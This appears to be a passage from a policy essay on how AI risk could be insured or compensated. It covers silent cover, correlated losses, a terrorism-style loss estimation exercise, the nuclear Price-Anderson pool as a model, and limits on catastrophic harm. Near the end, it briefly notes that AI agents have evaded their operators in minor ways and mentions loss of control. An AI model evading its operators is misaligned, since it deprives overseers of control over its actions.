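Insurance policies that don't mention AI may also cover it by accident. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports an estimate that more than 90% of insurers' AI exposure is in such "silent" cover, and that most of it is unpriced. When insurers don't price this risk, a company that supervises its AI agents carefully pays the same premium as one that doesn't. The estimate comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, and some people in the industry dismiss such warnings as part of a sales campaign.

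*Artificial Insurance* (Kenneally, 2025) compares seven common types of policy with 15 kinds of AI risk. It lists actions an AI system takes on its own among the largest gaps in coverage, because policies rarely cover them unless there was also a security failure. These ratings are expert judgments, not an analysis of claims. But if they are right, the distributor whose AI purchasing agent ordered $12 million of unwanted food would probably get nothing from its insurer. It couldn't recover much from the model's developer either. OpenAI's standard business terms, for example, limit what it owes a customer to the fees paid over the previous 12 months.

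The distributor may be able to buy specialist insurance. Armilla, one of several small AI insurers, sells policies of up to $25 million against AI systems that perform badly or give wrong answers. That limit is more than twice the distributor's risk capacity. The insurance market is therefore closer to covering a catastrophic loss to a company than a catastrophe for the public.

Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect worries about AI's insurability to prove "exaggerated or unwarranted" because they think a market will develop, as it did for cyberattacks. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and enforced their security requirements inconsistently. More insurance would compensate more victims, but it would make AI safer only if insurers checked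 what their customers were doing.

### What insurers call a catastrophe

For an insurer, a catastrophe is an event that produces many claims at once. The nerve agent attack with 60 injuries might lead to one very large claim against one developer, which an insurer can limit in the contract. Insurers are more afraid of a defect in a popular model that causes, in the words of Aon's Kevin Kalinich, "1,000 or 10,000 losses".

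Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million to an AI failure. The expected cost is the same whether or not the failures are connected:

10,000 × 1% × $1 million = $100 million per year

If the failures are independent, about 100 companies will claim each year and rarely more than 130, so the insurer can pay nearly every year's claims with $130 million. If all 10,000 companies use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. It has to either charge much more than $100 million a year to keep that much capital available or refuse the business.

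This is a third meaning of "catastrophe", because nobody in the example is hurt and a $1 million loss need not put a company out of business. The failure might not meet California's definition either, since a mistake by a model isn't on the list of conduct. CSIS compares this kind of risk to terrorism, pandemics and nuclear accidents, for which private insurers have needed governments to take on the largest losses.

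*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 industry report, argues that insurers could offer AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry coordinates. According to the report, covering mass-casualty weapons, collapsing infrastructure and loss of control will probably require other arrangements, such as an insurer jointly owned by the frontier developers, or catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if the disaster happens.

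### Putting a price on hypothetical disasters

Insurers normally estimate losses from past claims, but there are none for AI disasters. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose that the US government have insurers estimate the cost of hypothetical AI disasters, as it already does for terrorism.

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 requires certain insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses. In an extreme attack, the federal government pays most of the losses above a threshold. It then recovers some or all of the money through surcharges on later premiums, depending on the size of the insured losses. Every year, the Treasury Department collects data from insurers, and part of that exercise works like this:

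1. Treasury officials describe one attack in detail. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centers in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider with malware. Insurers are to assume that the provider restores service within a week.
2. Each insurer estimates its total losses from the attack, including property damage, economic losses and disability claims.
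3. The insurer works out how much it would pay itself and how much the government would pay.
4. An outside data company combines the answers and passes them to the Treasury without the insurers' names.

All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% respond. In one modeled attack on nuclear plants, total losses exceeded $240 billion. The whole terrorism insurance program costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

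An AI scenario might be that a widely used medical model gives wrong doses in 2,000 hospitals for a week. Estimating the cost would mean putting deaths, lawsuits and lost business into dollars, and it could reveal precautions that hospitals could take now. The estimate would not be enough to set an insurance premium, because the scenario assumes that the disaster happens, and an insurer would also need to estimate how likely it is.

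The exercise would also have to cover uninsured losses. If insurers counted only what their own policies would pay, every new AI exclusion would lower the disaster's estimated cost, even though the same number of patients would die.

Carpenter and colleagues accept that an AI catastrophe could be much larger than a terrorist attack and could set off other catastrophes. They reply that insurers already have to consider the consequences of pandemics and cyberattacks, whatever caused them, and that terrorism also seemed uninsurable in the fall of 2001. The second reply is weaker. Terrorism insurance recovered with government backing, so its recovery doesn't show that private insurers could bear the largest AI losses alone.

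The government also couldn't simply add AI to the existing program. FDD (2026), a think tank, told the Treasury that most cyber incidents at American companies probably don't count as terrorism, and that the program wasn't designed for cyber risk. An accidental AI failure is even further from what the law covers. But Carpenter and colleagues are proposing a similar exercise, and estimating losses doesn't commit the government to paying for those losses.

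### The nuclear precedent

American nuclear law combines liability with proof that the industry can pay. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because investors and utilities would not build reactors while facing unlimited claims. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of money for victims:

- **The plant's own insurance.** Each site must carry $500 million of liability cover. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million in 2025.
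- **The industry's pool.** If damages exceed $500 million, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the rest, up to about $158 million per reactor plus a 5% surcharge.

Together, the two layers come to:

$0.5 billion + 95 × $165.9 million ≈ $16.3 billion

The industry owes nothing above that amount, and Congress decides whether to pay the rest. In return, reactor owners accept all liability to the public for an accident. After a severe release of radiation, they must also give up most of their legal defenses, so victims don't have to prove who was at fault. The pool gives each owner a financial reason to care about safety at every other plant.

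Ordinary property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, and some now exclude AI. Victims of a nuclear accident have another source of compensation, but if a company's policy excludes AI, the people its AI harms may have only the company's assets to claim against.

Supporters say the system guarantees compensation at little cost to taxpayers. Critics call the limit a subsidy, because the industry doesn't pay the full cost of the worst accidents. Fukushima, where three reactors released radiation in 2011, has caused more than $90 billion in damages. For a similar accident in the United States, the limit would be $47.8 billion, a little over half of that. Payment could also be slow, since an owner pays at most $24.7 million per reactor each year and would need more than six years to pay its full share. Nobody knows how well the pool would work, because no American accident has exceeded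 the first layer. The most expensive, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million.

### A nuclear-style law for AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has called for compulsory liability insurance for AI companies, modelled on nuclear insurance. CSIS describes an industry proposal with layers like those of nuclear insurance. About $500 million of private money would cover losses first, followed by an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars and then the government.

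There are far fewer frontier developers than nuclear reactors. If five developers had to supply a $15 billion pool, each would owe $3 billion. Anthropic, which had $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's count, could pay that, but the developer with $2 billion could not. The law could set shares by company size, although the largest companies would then pay for the mistakes of the smallest. A disaster might also cause investors to abandon the whole industry just when developers had to pay into the pool.

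A simpler law could require developers to show proof of funds before a release. If it required $1 billion of insurance, OpenAI's reported cover would fall at least $700 million short. If it also accepted cash, the richest developers would qualify easily, while smaller ones might have to leave the market.

CSIS also notes that nuclear accidents are easy to identify because plants stand in known places under one regulator. A flaw in an AI model could cause losses at thousands of unrelated companies, and it might take months to trace them to the same source. A law would therefore have to specify which losses count as one AI catastrophe and who decides. Vague wording can lead to expensive disputes. After the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses, and settled only in January 2024.

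California's definition would be a poor trigger for compensation because it leaves out most accidents, and a court might not treat six months of wrong diagnoses in 5,000 clinics as a single incident. A narrow definition may be enough for deciding what a developer has to write about, but victims of an excluded accident would have no claim on the compensation pool.

### Harm that nobody can pay for

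The main objection to insurance and liability is that the worst outcomes are too large to pay for afterwards. At $13.2 million per death, a pandemic that killed a million people would cost $13.2 trillion, and Anthropic's $131 billion would cover about 1% of that. Money also can't compensate the dead, and if everyone died, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

One reply is that a company can pay for the risk of a disaster even if it could not pay for the disaster itself. A government could charge the developer with $2 billion an annual fee of $50 million, the same as the full premium, and cut it to $25 million once the safeguard was in place. The developer could afford the fee, no insurer would need to hold $50 billion, and the lower fee would cover the cost of the safeguard. But the fee depends on the estimated probability of the disaster. If another assessor put it at one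 in 100,000, the fee would be $500,000 and the safeguard would no longer be worth buying.

A court could instead charge the developer for the larger risk when a smaller accident reveals it. Suppose the flaw that might cause the $50 billion disaster also causes a $20 million accident about once every ten years. If the developer had to pay an extra $500 million after each accident, the extra payments would average $50 million a year, the same as the fee. The developer could pay that amount and would have a strong reason to fix the flaw after the first accident, or even before it.

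But the extra payment is 25 times the actual damage, and the US Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the harm. A legislature might get around that by creating a separate penalty. The approach also depends on there being small accidents with the same cause as the large one. A model that evades its operators will probably do so in minor ways first, as OpenAI's agents did, but a model that can help make a pandemic virus might cause no smaller accident before it contributes to a pandemic.

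For an AI release that might kill a million people, a legislature could set a limit on the probability, as British regulators do for accidents that kill 50 or more people, and forbid the release if it exceeds that limit. This rule would also depend on an uncertain estimate, but nobody would have to put a price on a million deaths or have the money to pay for them.
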